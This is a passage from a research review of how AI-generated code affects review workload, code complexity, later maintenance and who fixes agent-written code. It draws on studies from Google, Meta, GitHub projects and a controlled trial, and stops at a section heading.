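Reviewers correct a lot of code before it is merged, and counts of later fixes or outages don't include those corrections. Reviewers seem to spend somewhat more effort on an AI-generated change than on a human-written one of the same size. But AI has also made changes longer and more numerous, which has probably added more to reviewers' workloads than anything specific to AI code.

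### What Google's reviewers did

Tran and colleagues used Google's authorship records to compare how AI-generated and human-written C++ changes fared in review between April 2025 and April 2026.

| Measure | AI changes relative to human changes |
|---|---|
| Blocking threads | 1.92 times |
| Comments | 1.39 times |
| Rounds of review | 1.24 times |
| Time to merge | 1.19 times |
| Attempts to submit | 1.07 times |
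| Build failures | about 1.3 times |
| Sanitizer findings | about 1.3 times |
| Reverts | about 0.9 times |

The near-doubling of blocking threads is the clearest sign of extra work, since a reviewer has to raise each thread and the author has to settle it. Build failures and sanitizer findings (errors, such as misuse of memory, that a tool detects while a program runs) take reviewers less work because machines find them. In Tran and colleagues' monthly figures, the build failure rate is consistently higher for AI code than for human code, by about 30% in the median month. They call the two rates "comparable" in their summary, but the monthly figures are the better guide.

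All the review ratios compare AI changes with human changes without adjusting for other differences between the two groups. The researchers describe a plan to compare changes of similar size from the same month and part of the company, but they publish no adjusted ratios for review.

Size alone could explain much of the gap. AI changes were about 2.7 times as long as human ones (medians of 89 and 33 lines) but drew 1.39 times as many comments, or roughly half as many per line. The per-line comparison probably favors AI code too much, because people tend to skim long changes. If comments and blocking threads instead grew with the square root of length, the size difference would predict a ratio of about 1.64 for both, which is more than the actual ratio for comments but less than the one for blocking threads. The published figures aren't enough to determine whether a 50-line AI change takes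 more reviewing than a 50-line human one.

Most of the faults that static analysis found in the AI code were minor. AI-generated C++ had slightly fewer warnings about correctness and safety than human code (0.94 times the rate). Two categories made up 82% of the AI code's excess warnings over human code. One covers how files depend on each other, and nearly all of its warnings concerned header files, which C++ programs use to share declarations. The other covers needless copying of data and wasteful use of memory. Tran and colleagues did not sort the reviewers' comments into these categories, so it is only a guess that reviewers objected to the same things.

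Review did not reliably catch the inefficient code. The researchers found no clear link between how long or how often code was reviewed and whether inefficient AI code survived. This helps explain how AI-heavy functions could pass review and still have the 5 to 8% higher growth in processor and memory use described earlier.

The researchers also tested whether better instructions could prevent these problems. They took 50 C++ functions with at least one efficiency warning each, deleted the body of each function, and asked a coding agent to rewrite it from the function's inputs, outputs and purpose. The agent received either a plain request, a request with general feedback, or a request that named the kinds of inefficiency to avoid. Running each prompt three times per function produced 450 functions.

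With the plain request, the agent's functions had an average of 1.26 efficiency warnings, almost the same as the originals (1.28). Specific feedback reduced the average by 11.1%, to 1.12. It also raised an efficiency score from 0.294 to 0.385, where 1 means the new function used fewer resources than the original, 0.5 means about the same, and 0 means more. So even with specific feedback, the agent's functions used more resources than the originals more often than they used fewer. The experiment is small and did not involve reviewers, so it can't show whether such feedback would save them any work.

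### Changes of the same size

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) makes a fairer comparison. It analysed 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026 at a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling engineers' output with AI within a year. The company labels the pull requests it attributes to AI. The study compared labelled and unlabelled pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for the number of lines and files changed.

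After the goal was in place, labelled pull requests drew about 9% more comments from people and took 20% longer to get from the first human review to a merge, but went through no more rounds of review. He and colleagues take this as a sign that reviewers were more engaged, not that authors had more rework to do. The longer wait might not involve extra work for anyone, since an author with several AI-written changes open at once may be slower to answer comments.

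Developers may have used AI for more complicated work, which would attract more comments whoever wrote it, so the 9% may be too high. The 20% is probably too low, because the company began letting AI approve some pull requests late in the study, which shortened many waits. Still, 9% is a better guide than Google's 39% to how much more reviewers comment on AI code of a given length.

### More changes for each reviewer

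At the same company, the number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many pull requests to review on average, which matters far more than a 9% rise in comments.

The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with at least one review comment written by a person fell from about 39% to 21%. The median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many without comment.

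This makes review effort hard to measure from company records, because a team that stops reading its AI code will leave few comments and approve changes quickly. The share of pull requests that were reverts declined slightly at this company, and authors were no more likely to follow an AI-labelled change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues conclude that quality did not suddenly drop, but add that these measures miss incidents and slower damage to the codebase.

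Meta has reported similar pressure. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) found that the number of significant lines in each change that people merged rose by 105.9% in a year. Changes per developer each month rose by 51%, and the researchers attribute over 80% of that increase to AI agents. If the two figures apply to the same developers, each one now produces about 3.1 times as many lines for others to review (2.059 × 1.51). The share of changes that reviewers looked at within 24 hours fell, but Adams and colleagues don't say by how much. They also mention large groups with thousands of changes waiting for review.

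A survey for LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, suggests that these companies are not unusual. According to *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents that...* (Kerner, 2026), 45% of 377 engineers and managers in the US and Europe named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. Two thirds said pull requests had grown. Review had become slower for 38% and faster for 25%. CodeRabbit, which sponsored the survey, sells AI code review and benefits if companies believe their human reviewers can't keep up.

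Kerner also cites a survey by BairesDev, a software outsourcing company, in which 67% of developers spent more time reviewing AI-generated code than a year earlier. Almost anyone whose colleagues had started using AI would spend more time reviewing AI-generated code, even if their total reviewing time had stayed the same.

### Authors who have not read their own code

Interviews and surveys can help explain why a review was difficult, which records of comments and waiting times can't. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and collected 2,590 survey responses from others there. Three of the four researchers work at Microsoft. The survey ran from late July to August 2026, so it covers much more recent tools than the Google study does.

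People who had worked as developers before AI tools arrived compared their experience of code review then and now. Between 242 and 317 of them answered each question in this table. The remaining respondents to each question reported no change.

| Problem in review | More often than before AI | Less often |
|---|---|---|
| The change was too large | 60% | 13% |
| The author could not explain or justify a change | 49% | 26% |
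| The reviewer was less thorough than they wanted to be | 47% | 19% |
| The reviewer spent extra time on a poorly explained change | 42% | 25% |
| The code was subtly incorrect | 40% | 26% |
| The change lacked evidence of adequate testing | 34% | 34% |
| The author's revisions did not address the comments | 24% | 31% |
| The description left out needed context | 20% | 47% |

Keeping up with the volume had become harder for 56% and easier for 22%. The same share, 56%, agreed that reviewing drained them more than it used to.

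Interviewees described colleagues who submit AI code without reading it. One said, "They don't look at the code they're producing," and added that authors, when asked about a choice, would answer that the AI had made it and they had left it. Another tried to coach an author's AI tool through review comments, but the tool still failed to do the job properly. In both cases, the reviewer did work that the author would once have done before asking for a review.

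Reviewers used to read a trusted colleague's code more lightly, but they can no longer tell how much of it the colleague wrote or checked. One interviewee now reviews every pull request as carefully as they would once have reviewed an intern's. Such care can be justified, because some faulty AI code looks correct. An interviewee recalled an AI fix that solved the reported problem but would have broken how people view their mail in about 99% of cases, and the team noticed only after merging it.

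The survey doesn't support everything the interviewees said. They complained of authors ignoring comments and of the same mistakes recurring across pull requests, but survey respondents said both had become less common. Respondents also said that pull request descriptions had improved, though interviewees said AI-written ones often leave out why the author made the change. The interviewees were senior developers, most of them chosen for their heavy review loads, and some worked on old codebases where AI tools do badly. Their experience may be typical only of the busiest reviewers.

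These are all opinions from one company. Only 9% of the people surveyed responded, and those with complaints may have been more likely to reply. People may also remember reviewing before AI as easier than it was.

### AI tools as reviewers

If AI produces more code than people can review, AI might also review it. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 82% of respondents had used AI in code review. Most thought it had improved the quality of their reviews (78%) and made them faster (68%).

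Yet respondents who used or encountered AI review more did not find it easier to keep up with reviews, by any of four measures of use or exposure. Those who had used it reported slightly more difficulty than those who had not, most likely because busy reviewers turn to AI. Faster reviews may also not offset an increase in their number. If AI cuts the time per review by 20% but the number of reviews doubles, total review time still rises by 60%.

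Checking the AI reviewer's output also takes work. Of the people who answered, 54% said that at least half the time AI comments missed important issues, 53% that they were too long or complicated, and 28% that they were difficult or slow to verify. When asked what helped most, respondents favoured having authors or AI tools check a change before a human reviewer sees it. That moves some of the work back to the author, but nobody has measured how much reviewing time it saves.

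Studies of individual review bots have reached opposite results. *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024), by Cihan, Haratian and colleagues, found that developers at one company acted on 73.8% of a bot's comments. However, the average pull request took 8 hours 20 minutes to close after the company adopted the bot, up from 5 hours 52 minutes. In one of the projects, the time fell by about half. Atlassian, which makes software for development teams, reported a 30.8% fall in the median time to complete a pull request with its own review bot, according to Pipeline Mag's AI-written article *AI Review Bots Didn't Shorten the Pull Request Queue, Microsoft Study Finds* (2026). Neither result comes from a randomized experiment, so other changes at the companies could have contributed. The 2024 bot also used much weaker models than those available now.

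Meta lets some code changes merge without human review. Its system, RADAR, first checks where a change came from and excludes sensitive code. For most kinds of change, a machine-learning model then estimates how likely the change is to cause an incident, and a language model reads the code. The language model can approve a change only if its confidence is at least 8 out of 10 and every part of the change falls into a category that Meta considers safe, such as removing unused code or adding tests. RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 when the paper was written.

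Meta's developers reverted these changes at a third of the rate of others, and the changes caused production incidents at one fiftieth of the rate. But RADAR selects changes that look safe, so the low rates are evidence that it selects well, not that an AI reviewer is as good as a person on the same code. Adams and colleagues report that median review time was 35% shorter than for human-reviewed changes, and that the time to close a change fell by "over 330%". The second figure can't be right as written, because a duration can't fall by more than 100%. They may mean that human-reviewed changes took more than three or four times as long to close.

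The paper also gives a rare direct figure for rework before a merge. Meta's agent for routine tasks, RACER, was merging about 3,000 changes a week, and 59% of its changes were merged without human revisions. The rest needed some, even though the tasks were well defined, such as removing unused code and fixing style errors.

Few companies have controls as elaborate as Meta's. In the LeadDev survey, 47% of respondents said their organisation relied on AI agents to review their own code, although 82% said developers still checked most or all AI code by hand before merging. An agent that misinterprets a task may well repeat the mistake when it reviews the result. Nearly a quarter of respondents said their organisation tracked no review metrics, so many companies would not know if agents were missing their own errors.

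### Would a maintainer merge it?

The Google results cover a mix of models up to April 2026, and newer models may leave reviewers less to correct. In LeadDev's *AI code is correct and still costs you more* (2026), Kelly Blincoe, a software engineering researcher at the University of Auckland, expects AI code to keep improving but thinks fitting it into a system's architecture will remain a problem.

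*FrontierCode 2.0*, a benchmark released in October 2026 by Cognition, the company behind Devin, grades AI-written changes on whether a project's maintainer would merge them. Older coding benchmarks mostly check whether the code passes tests, but a maintainer may still send back a change that passes every test.

*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version of the benchmark. Maintainers of 36 open-source projects helped to write 150 tasks based on their own code, spending more than 40 hours on each task. For every task they listed their review criteria: correct behaviour, no damage to existing features, useful tests, no unnecessary edits, and code that follows the project's conventions. They marked some criteria as blockers, meaning that they would refuse to merge a change that failed one. Software checks some criteria automatically, and a language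 model judges others, such as readability. *FrontierCode 1.1*, a description by the independent research group Epoch AI, also emphasises that passing the tests is not enough.

One task gives an example of a blocker. The agent had to create a single function for printing warnings and use it throughout a C++ project. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 sent only the first line through the new function and printed the rest directly. The user would see the same text, but if somebody later changed the function to send warnings elsewhere, only the first line would move. The maintainer's criteria ruled out splitting warnings this way, so the change failed.

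Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0, the best result in the comparison Anthropic published in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). This score is not the share of its changes that maintainers would merge. In the first version of FrontierCode, a change that failed any blocker scored zero, and one that cleared them all earned a weighted share of the available points. A model that cleared the blockers on 60% of tasks and earned 82% of the points on those would score about 49%. If version 2.0 kept this rule, Claude Fable 5.2 cleared the blockers on at least 49.1% of tasks, and possibly on many more.

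The score also depends heavily on the choice of tasks. On the first version, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. Scores from different versions are therefore not comparable, and none can be used to predict how often an ordinary team would reject AI code on everyday work. Cognition also sells a coding agent, though its benchmark does not make such agents look good.

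FrontierCode grades a change as the agent submits it, before any reviewer has replied, so it can suggest how often a strong model's work would need correcting but not how long a person would spend on the corrections. A failed blocker can mean anything from a design that has to be redone to a few lines of logging that an agent could correct in a minute.

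## Do flaws left in AI code slow later work?

Flaws left in AI code probably slow later work somewhat, but the evidence is mixed. Projects that adopt AI tools accumulate more warnings and more complicated code, and one statistical model links both to lower output in the following month. Yet in a randomised trial, developers took no longer to extend code that others had written with AI than code written without it.

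### Warnings that AI commits introduce

Liu and colleagues applied their before-and-after static analysis to 302,579 commits that carried an AI tool's mark. The commits changed Python, JavaScript or TypeScript files in 6,299 public repositories and introduced 484,366 issues.

| Type of issue | Number | Share of all issues | Commits that introduced any |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code smells | 432,748 | 89.3% | 25,740 |
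| Correctness issues | 28,931 | 6.0% | 1,650 |
| Security issues | 22,687 | 4.7% | 5,142 |

A code smell is a pattern that tends to make code harder to read or change, such as a variable that nothing uses, or an instruction that catches every error and ignores it. A program with hundreds of smells can still work correctly, so a smell is a sign that later work may take longer, not a fault. Liu and colleagues didn't measure how long later work took.

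Only 9.1% of the commits introduced any issues, but those commits averaged 17.5 each. More than 80% of the correctness issues were undefined names, like the one in librealsense. One missing definition can set off a warning on every line that uses the name, so the total probably overstates the number of separate mistakes. When two of the researchers checked 99 issues by hand, 14 were false alarms.

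Of the issues that could be tracked, 22.7% were still in their project's latest version. The share was similar for issues less than three months old (21.3%) and those more than nine months old (22.8%). If developers removed issues steadily, far fewer of the old ones would be left. Most flaws seem to disappear early and the rest stay, although the two age groups come from different commits. In Stirling-PDF, a tool for editing PDF files, a maintainer removed an unused variable the day after Claude added it. In firecrawl, a tool for collecting web pages, an undefined name that Devin had introduced lasted 42 days.

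The 22.7% figure is approximate. In the hand check, the software correctly classified 84 of 99 issues as present or gone. The software also counts an issue as gone if somebody deleted the whole file, possibly for unrelated reasons.

AI commits also fixed 439,817 code smells, slightly more than they introduced, but they introduced about 1.5 times as many security issues as they fixed. The counting rules favour the AI tools, because a new issue counts only if it is on a line that the commit changed, while an old issue counts as fixed whenever it disappears from the file. Deleting an old function therefore counts as fixing every smell in it.

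The study had no human group, so these figures don't show whether AI code is worse than human code. The 9.1% would be a bad result if human commits of the same size introduced issues 5% of the time, but a good one if they did so 15% of the time.

### A comparison with matched human code

Mao and colleagues compared AI-written code, which they had found through comments such as "generated by ChatGPT", with older human code of about the same length. They matched 36,855 functions and similar units, and 7,471 whole files. The human code for each match came from the same repository, was in the same language, and dated from a period when the project had reached a mature size and was no longer growing or shrinking quickly.

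CodeQL, a static analysis tool, raised 10.04 alerts per 1,000 lines of the AI code and 13.56 per 1,000 lines of the human code. Roughly 70% of the difference came from two minor categories, unused assignments and code that can never run, which made up 44.6% of the AI alerts and 51.0% of the human ones. Rates of high-risk alerts were almost identical (0.51 and 0.52). The results varied by programming language, and in C the AI code had more alerts.

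The AI and human code were indistinguishable or very slightly different on most measures of structure, including how deeply the code nests its conditions. But about 27% of the human lines duplicated code in another file, compared with 13% of the AI lines. GitClear's worries about copying would suggest the opposite. The difference held when the researchers used only one human match for each piece of AI code.

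The AI code fared worse over time. After 7 days there was little difference, but within 30 and 90 days developers had returned to the AI code more often, changed more of it, and were slightly more likely to follow it with a fix. Other studies also found modestly higher bug-fix rates. The averages were low, which suggests that a small number of commits needed repeated attention.

Part of this gap may come from how the human and AI code were matched. The human code dates from stable periods, when people presumably had less reason to revisit recent work, while the AI code could come from any later period, including a burst of new development. The alert counts have a different weakness, because developers who credit ChatGPT in a comment may also be more likely to check its output.

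### What happened after projects adopted Cursor

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2026) estimates what projects would have looked like without AI, which counting warnings commit by commit can't show. It compares 806 GitHub projects that adopted Cursor with 1,380 similar ones that didn't. The study dates each adoption from the first commit that touched a Cursor configuration file, usually between August 2024 and March 2025, and follows every project monthly until August 2025.

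The researchers used a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose a project has 100 warnings before it adopts Cursor and 150 afterwards. Projects pick up warnings as they grow, so some of the 50 new ones would have appeared without Cursor. If similar projects that didn't use Cursor went from 100 to 120 over the same months, the estimated effect of Cursor is the remaining 30 warnings.

The comparison works only if the two groups would have changed in the same way without Cursor. Nobody can observe that, but the researchers found no significant sign that the groups were diverging before adoption on any of their five measures. They had also chosen comparison projects that matched the adopters in main language and in recent activity, such as pull requests, contributors and stars.

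In the first month, projects added three to five times as many lines as the comparison predicted, but the gain had gone after two months. Warnings and complexity rose and stayed up. Over the whole period after adoption, they were 30% and 42% higher, respectively. The complexity score comes from SonarQube, another static analysis tool, and is meant to reflect how hard code is for a person to follow. It rises with each branch or loop, and rises faster when one sits inside another.

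These are effects of adding Cursor to whatever tools a project already used, since developers in both groups may have had Copilot or ChatGPT. A Cursor configuration file may mean only that somebody tried it. But warnings and complexity rose more in projects where the people who edited those files had made at least 80% of the commits, which makes it more likely that Cursor caused the rises.

In *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents*, Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026) applied the same design to coding agents, using projects in the AIDev dataset that had at least ten agent pull requests. They separated 401 projects where an agent was the first visible AI tool from 117 that already used an AI code editor.

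| Average change after adoption | Cursor | Agent as first AI tool | Agent after an AI editor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commits | +3% (not significant) | +36% | +3% (not significant) |
| Lines added | +29% | +77% | −6% (not significant) |
| Static analysis warnings | +30% | +18% | +19% (not significant) |
| Complexity | +42% | +35% | +43% |

Complexity rose by a similar amount in every group, whether or not output rose. The evidence is weakest for projects that already had an AI editor, because their complexity was significantly above the comparison group's two months before the first agent pull request. Their earlier AI tools, or something else about the projects, may have started the rise.

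Average effects can hide large differences between projects. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) split the same projects by whether they had committed files of instructions for AI tools, such as coding conventions or rules. Among projects whose first AI tool was an agent, complexity rose 53% without such files and 27% with them. Warnings rose 1.7 times as much in projects without the files. Output rose in both groups.

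A few pages of instructions might keep an agent's code simpler, but teams that write them may also review and test more carefully. The researchers warn about this and present the finding as a hypothesis. In a separate sample of company repositories, they found that 73.8% of instruction files had never been edited after the first commit, so few teams seem to be refining them.

### How much the extra complexity slows a project

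Higher complexity matters for rework only if it makes later changes slower. He and colleagues tested this with a panel model, which follows many projects over time and relates each month's output to the state of the code the month before. Leaving out the less important terms, it is

log(lines added next month) = 1.044 × Cursor − 0.718 × log(complexity) + other terms

The "Cursor" variable is 1 once a project has adopted the tool and 0 otherwise. The other terms include the project's previous output, the size of its codebase and a baseline for each month. Output and complexity can affect each other, so the researchers estimated the link using complexity from earlier months, which later output can't have influenced.

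Because the equation uses logarithms, its coefficients describe proportional changes. Adopting Cursor multiplies the lines added by e^1.044, or about 2.84. Doubling complexity multiplies the lines added in the next month by 2^−0.718, or about 0.61, a drop of about 39%. A parallel model for warnings has a coefficient of −0.588, so doubling warnings reduces lines added by about 33%. The paper's text reports larger drops of 64.5% and 50.3% respectively, but these don't follow from the coefficients in its table.

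To find out how much complexity would cancel the gain from Cursor, set the two effects against each other:

2.84 × k^−0.718 = 1, so k ≈ 4.3

Complexity would have to reach 4.3 times its starting level, or warnings 5.9 times theirs. He and colleagues describe these as increases of about three and five times, and consider them unlikely. Complexity rose 42%, which by the same formula would reduce the next month's lines of code by about 22%.

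That calculation depends on a 2.84-fold increase in output, which is much closer to the surge in the first month than to the average gain of 29%. If Cursor's underlying gain had been only 29%, a 42% rise in complexity would have been enough to cancel it. The estimated slowdown is therefore large enough to matter to a team with a more ordinary gain, though too small to cancel a near-tripling of output.

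He and colleagues think the gain was also short-lived because many developers became frustrated with Cursor and stopped using it. Output stayed higher in months when people were still editing the Cursor configuration. But editing that file takes a commit, so those months were certain to include some activity.

The results for agents also suggest that complexity doesn't quickly cancel a gain in output. In projects where an agent was the first AI tool, complexity was about 49% above the comparison level after five months, but Agarwal and colleagues found between 49% and 109% more lines added through the sixth month. Output may fall later, and it might have been higher without the extra complexity.

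Lines added are a crude measure of output. A team that spends a month simplifying its code will delete a lot and add little, so that month will appear as a slowdown in the model. The lost output counts as rework if the extra complexity prompted the cleanup, but not if the team had planned it anyway.

Warnings rose mainly because the projects had more code. In the panel model, adopting Cursor had no detectable effect on warnings when the size of the codebase and its recent history were held constant. But complexity was still about 9% higher with Cursor after the same adjustments. He and colleagues conclude that the code written with Cursor was inherently more complex than human code, though the comparison projects may have contained AI code too.

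### A trial in which other developers took over the code

In *Echoes of AI*, Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) gave two groups of people the same job, which a repository study can't do. The 151 volunteers were mostly professional developers (95%). The experiment started with a small Java web application for finding recipes, about 2,500 lines long.

In the first phase, participants extended the application's search feature, and each handed in a working version. People using AI assistants, mostly Copilot, ChatGPT and Cursor, wrote 39 of the 76 versions, and people working without them wrote the other 37. In the second phase, 75 new developers each received one of these versions at random and had to add cost as another search condition without using AI. They weren't told who had written the code, and they could choose how much of it to tidy up.

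| Second developer's result | Code written with AI | Code written without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | 40 | 35 |
| Median time | 136 minutes | 173 minutes |
| Average CodeHealth score (1 to 10) | 8.49 | 8.44 |
| Median share of lines covered by tests | 70% | 70% |

None of the differences was statistically significant. The developers who took over AI-assisted code were 37 minutes faster at the median, but the 95% interval for the gap runs from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower. CodeScene, which employs Borg, owns CodeHealth, a score for how easy code is to maintain.

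People who used AI in the first phase finished in 30.7% less time at the median than those who didn't, and their code did not visibly create extra work for the next developer. The researchers randomly assigned which code the second developers inherited, but not who used AI in the first phase. They gave AI to people who already liked working with it, and that group included more Java beginners.

The style of the AI-assisted code seemed to influence what the next developer did. Among developers who took it over, 55% made an already complicated method worse, usually by adding another branch to the search, compared with 31% of those who took over code written without AI. In the second group, 26% introduced methods that passed around long lists of simple values, compared with 8% in the first. These differences roughly cancelled out in the overall score.

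The trial was too small to rule out a modest effect. Borg and colleagues had calculated that they needed 128 developers in the second phase for an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized difference. They had 75, which gave them about a 57% chance of detecting a medium-sized difference and about a 17% chance of detecting a small one. The times were also noisy. Nearly half of all participants didn't finish in one sitting, so the researchers asked them to estimate their working time, and some spent longer setting up Java than writing code.

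### How the trial and the repository studies can both be right

The trial held the size of the job fixed, while the repository studies followed codebases as they grew. Suppose a project has 10,000 lines and 130 warnings, or 13 per 1,000 lines. If AI helps its developers expand it to 14,000 lines and the rate falls to 12 per 1,000, the project will have 168 warnings, 29% more than before. A developer who takes over one small feature wouldn't notice any harm, but someone who maintains the whole project has more to read and check.

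In the trial, four AI users each added more than 2,000 lines of code, including one who added 10,788, while nobody working without AI added more than 660. Borg and colleagues describe such bloat only as a risk for future work, because four cases are too few to show how it affects the next developer.

The AI-assisted code handed over in the trial also wasn't noticeably worse. Before the second phase, its average CodeHealth score was 8.3, compared with 8.4 for the other code. If complexity is what slows people down, the AI-assisted code had very little extra complexity to slow them. Even the effect of the 9% extra complexity in the Cursor study would have been hard to detect. Under the panel model, that increase would reduce the next month's lines of code by about 6%. If that carried over to the trial, a 173-minute task would take about 11 minutes longer, which is well inside the trial's margin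 of error.

The trial covered a single handover, days or weeks after the code was written, while complexity in the agent projects built up over months. It was 21% above the comparison level in the month of adoption, and that gap more than doubled over the next five months. An application of 2,500 lines is also small enough for one person to understand in an afternoon, which limits how much trouble a few awkward methods can cause.

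The studies also measured different things. Borg and colleagues timed people, the closest any of this work comes to measuring effort, but only on one task. The repository studies covered hundreds of real projects but measured warnings, complexity scores and lines of code, not working time. This kind of static analysis can miss problems such as the extra processor time that Google found in its AI-heavy functions.

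The tools also differed between studies. Participants in the trial worked in late 2024, mostly with code completion and chat. Cursor could already edit several files at once during the period that He and colleagues studied, and the agents in the other repository study could open their own pull requests. Complexity rose in those projects but not in the trial, perhaps because users have less opportunity to simplify each piece of code when a tool produces more at a time. Newer models may write simpler code, and the next developer may now have an AI tool to help read it. The second developers in the trial worked by hand, and the SonarQube score was designed for human readers, so neither result shows how much complicated code slows a team whose agents make most of the later changes.

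## Who does the cleanup?

People make most of the later changes to agent-written code, although agents write many of the fixes to their own recent work. Within a team, the extra work probably falls mostly on experienced developers, who review other people's changes and decide what to merge. The best-known evidence for this comes from the first version of Copilot and is weaker than its headline figures suggest.

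### Experienced developers after Copilot arrived

*AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (Xu, Medappa and colleagues, 2025) studies the preview of Copilot that GitHub gave a limited group of people in June 2021. The preview officially supported Python, JavaScript, TypeScript, Ruby and Go. The study compares open-source projects owned by Microsoft, GitHub's parent company, that were written mainly in those five languages with those written in seven others, such as Java and C#. It uses difference-in-differences, as the Cursor study does, on data from July 2020 to July 2022.

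Across 2,755 projects, developers in the supported languages added 17.7% more lines and opened 4.3% more pull requests than the comparison predicted. They also pushed 2.4% more follow-up commits to pull requests they had already submitted, after allowing for the number of pull requests. Xu and colleagues measure rework by these follow-up commits.

They then sorted 1,699 contributors by how many commits each had made before the preview. They call the most active quarter core developers.

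| Change after the preview | Least active quarter | Core developers |
|---|---|---|
| Commits | +43.5% | −19% |
| Pull requests opened | +17.7% | +6.7% (not significant) |
| Pull requests reviewed | +1.0% (not significant) | +6.5% (not significant) |
| Projects in which they reviewed | +0.6% (not significant) | +5.4% |

According to the paper's summary, core developers reviewed 6.5% more code and wrote 19% less of their own. The 95% interval for the review figure is about −1% to +14%, which includes zero. Core developers had averaged 166 reviews a year, so a 6.5% increase is also small in practice, at about 11 more a year. There is stronger evidence that they reviewed code in more projects.

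Core developers made 19% fewer commits but opened no fewer pull requests than before. They may have written less code, or put the same work into fewer, larger commits.

The sorting could also account for some of the 19% fall and the 43.5% rise, even if Copilot had no effect. People who commit unusually often one year will usually commit less the next, and those who commit unusually rarely will usually commit more. Comparing core developers in the supported languages with core developers in the other languages would cancel this out, but the published equation compares them with the trend for all contributors in the other languages. The same year-to-year shift would tend to lower core developers' review counts, so it doesn't explain the rise in reviewing.

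Xu and colleagues also couldn't see who used Copilot. Access to the preview was limited, mostly to Microsoft and GitHub staff and the maintainers of popular projects, so some of the less active contributors whose output rose most may not have had it. Anything else that changed in 2021 for Microsoft's Python or TypeScript projects but not its Java ones would look like an effect of Copilot.

That version of Copilot was built on OpenAI's GPT-3 and suggested code as a developer typed. It could not take on a whole task or open a pull request. The study describes a much weaker tool than those in use now, at a time when few people had it. Its main idea is that AI raises output among a project's peripheral contributors and adds review work for its core contributors. Newer evidence supports this idea better than the study's own numbers do. For example, at the company that He and colleagues studied,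 pull requests grew about twice as fast as the number of people reviewing them.

### Who repairs an agent's code

Studies seem to conflict on who maintains code written by agents. In *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?*, Sawada, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) tracked 508 files that agents had created in 100 popular projects, and 508 that people had created in the same projects, for at least six months each. People made 83.2% of the 1,543 later commits to the agents' files and 93.0% of the later commits to the human-created files.

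Takerngsaksiri and colleagues looked only at verified fixes and found that agents mostly repair their own work. Of the 263 fixes to agent merges, the agent that wrote the merged code opened 69.6%, people opened 27.4%, and other agents opened the rest.

The two studies count different things. Sawada and colleagues included every later commit to a file, whatever its purpose. Of these commits to the agents' files, only 11.7% were bug fixes, while 21.8% added features. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues counted only repairs to something the earlier pull request had broken, and only in the first 30 days. An agent could therefore fix most of its own early mistakes while people did nearly all the later work on the same files.

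In their November 2026 follow-up, Rahman and colleagues tested how much the answer depends on the way cleanup is measured. People made 87.7% of the 2,070 commits that changed agent code in their 215 projects. The researchers then counted lines and follow-up pull requests instead of commits, and looked at shorter periods after the merge.

| Share of changes that agents made | Code from supervised agents | Devin's code |
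|---|---|---|
| Lines, whole period | 9.8% | 5.7% |
| Commits, whole period | 11.4% | 14.3% |
| Commits, first 30 days | 12.3% | 22.5% |
| Follow-up pull requests, first 30 days | 13.3% | 25.5% |
| Follow-up pull requests, first 7 days | 15.6% | 29.9% |

People made most of the changes in every version. When an agent followed up on agent-written code, it was nearly always the agent that had written it. In the first 30 days, for example, Devin opened all 71 of the follow-up pull requests that agents made to its code. Rahman and colleagues conclude from these findings that the earlier results are compatible.

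The difference between fixes and all commits probably doesn't explain the whole gap, however. The language models that Rahman and colleagues used to classify changes labelled roughly 15% of agents' changes to Devin's code as repairs, compared with roughly 25% of people's changes. If agents made 14.3% of all the changes, their share of the repairs would be about

(0.143 × 0.15) ÷ (0.143 × 0.15 + 0.857 × 0.25) ≈ 9%

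In Takerngsaksiri and colleagues' data, Devin opened 72.7% of the verified fixes to its own merges. Some of that difference must come from the shorter period, the stricter definition of a fix and the different projects. AIDev also appears to be missing some human pull requests, which probably contributes. If it contained only half of the fixes people made, the original agent's share would fall from 69.6% to about 55%, so 69.6% is better read as an upper estimate.

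Some of Devin's apparent self-repair is also just continued work on the original task. Devin typically returned to its own code within 2.8 days of the merge, while Copilot took 42 days. Rahman and colleagues read 20 of these later changes from each agent and found that 14 of Devin's continued the original work, compared with 6 of Copilot's.

When a fix is credited to an agent, that is weak evidence that people did none of the work. Someone may have noticed the fault, described it to the agent, tested the result and approved it, and a count of commits leaves all of that out. "The same agent" also means only the same product, so if one developer uses Devin to write a feature and a colleague uses Devin to repair it, the fix counts as Devin repairing its own code, even though the colleague did the cleanup. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite research from before coding agents in which individual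 developers fixed about half of their own bugs. Nobody has published the equivalent figure for people who launch agents.

Conversely, commits under a person's name may contain an agent's work. Sawada and colleagues recognised agents only by their bot accounts, and left out Codex because it doesn't sign its commits. When Rahman and colleagues also counted co-author lines that named an agent, the human share of changes fell from 87.7% to 83.7%. The original pull requests in all three studies date from late 2024 to mid-2025, and agents have probably taken over more of this work since then.

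Takerngsaksiri and colleagues raise a longer-term problem. When a programmer leaves a team, experienced colleagues who worked alongside them usually take over the code. If an agent writes and repairs a feature, there may be no such colleague, and whoever has to fix a fault that the agent can't must learn the code from scratch.

### Why authors leave work for other people

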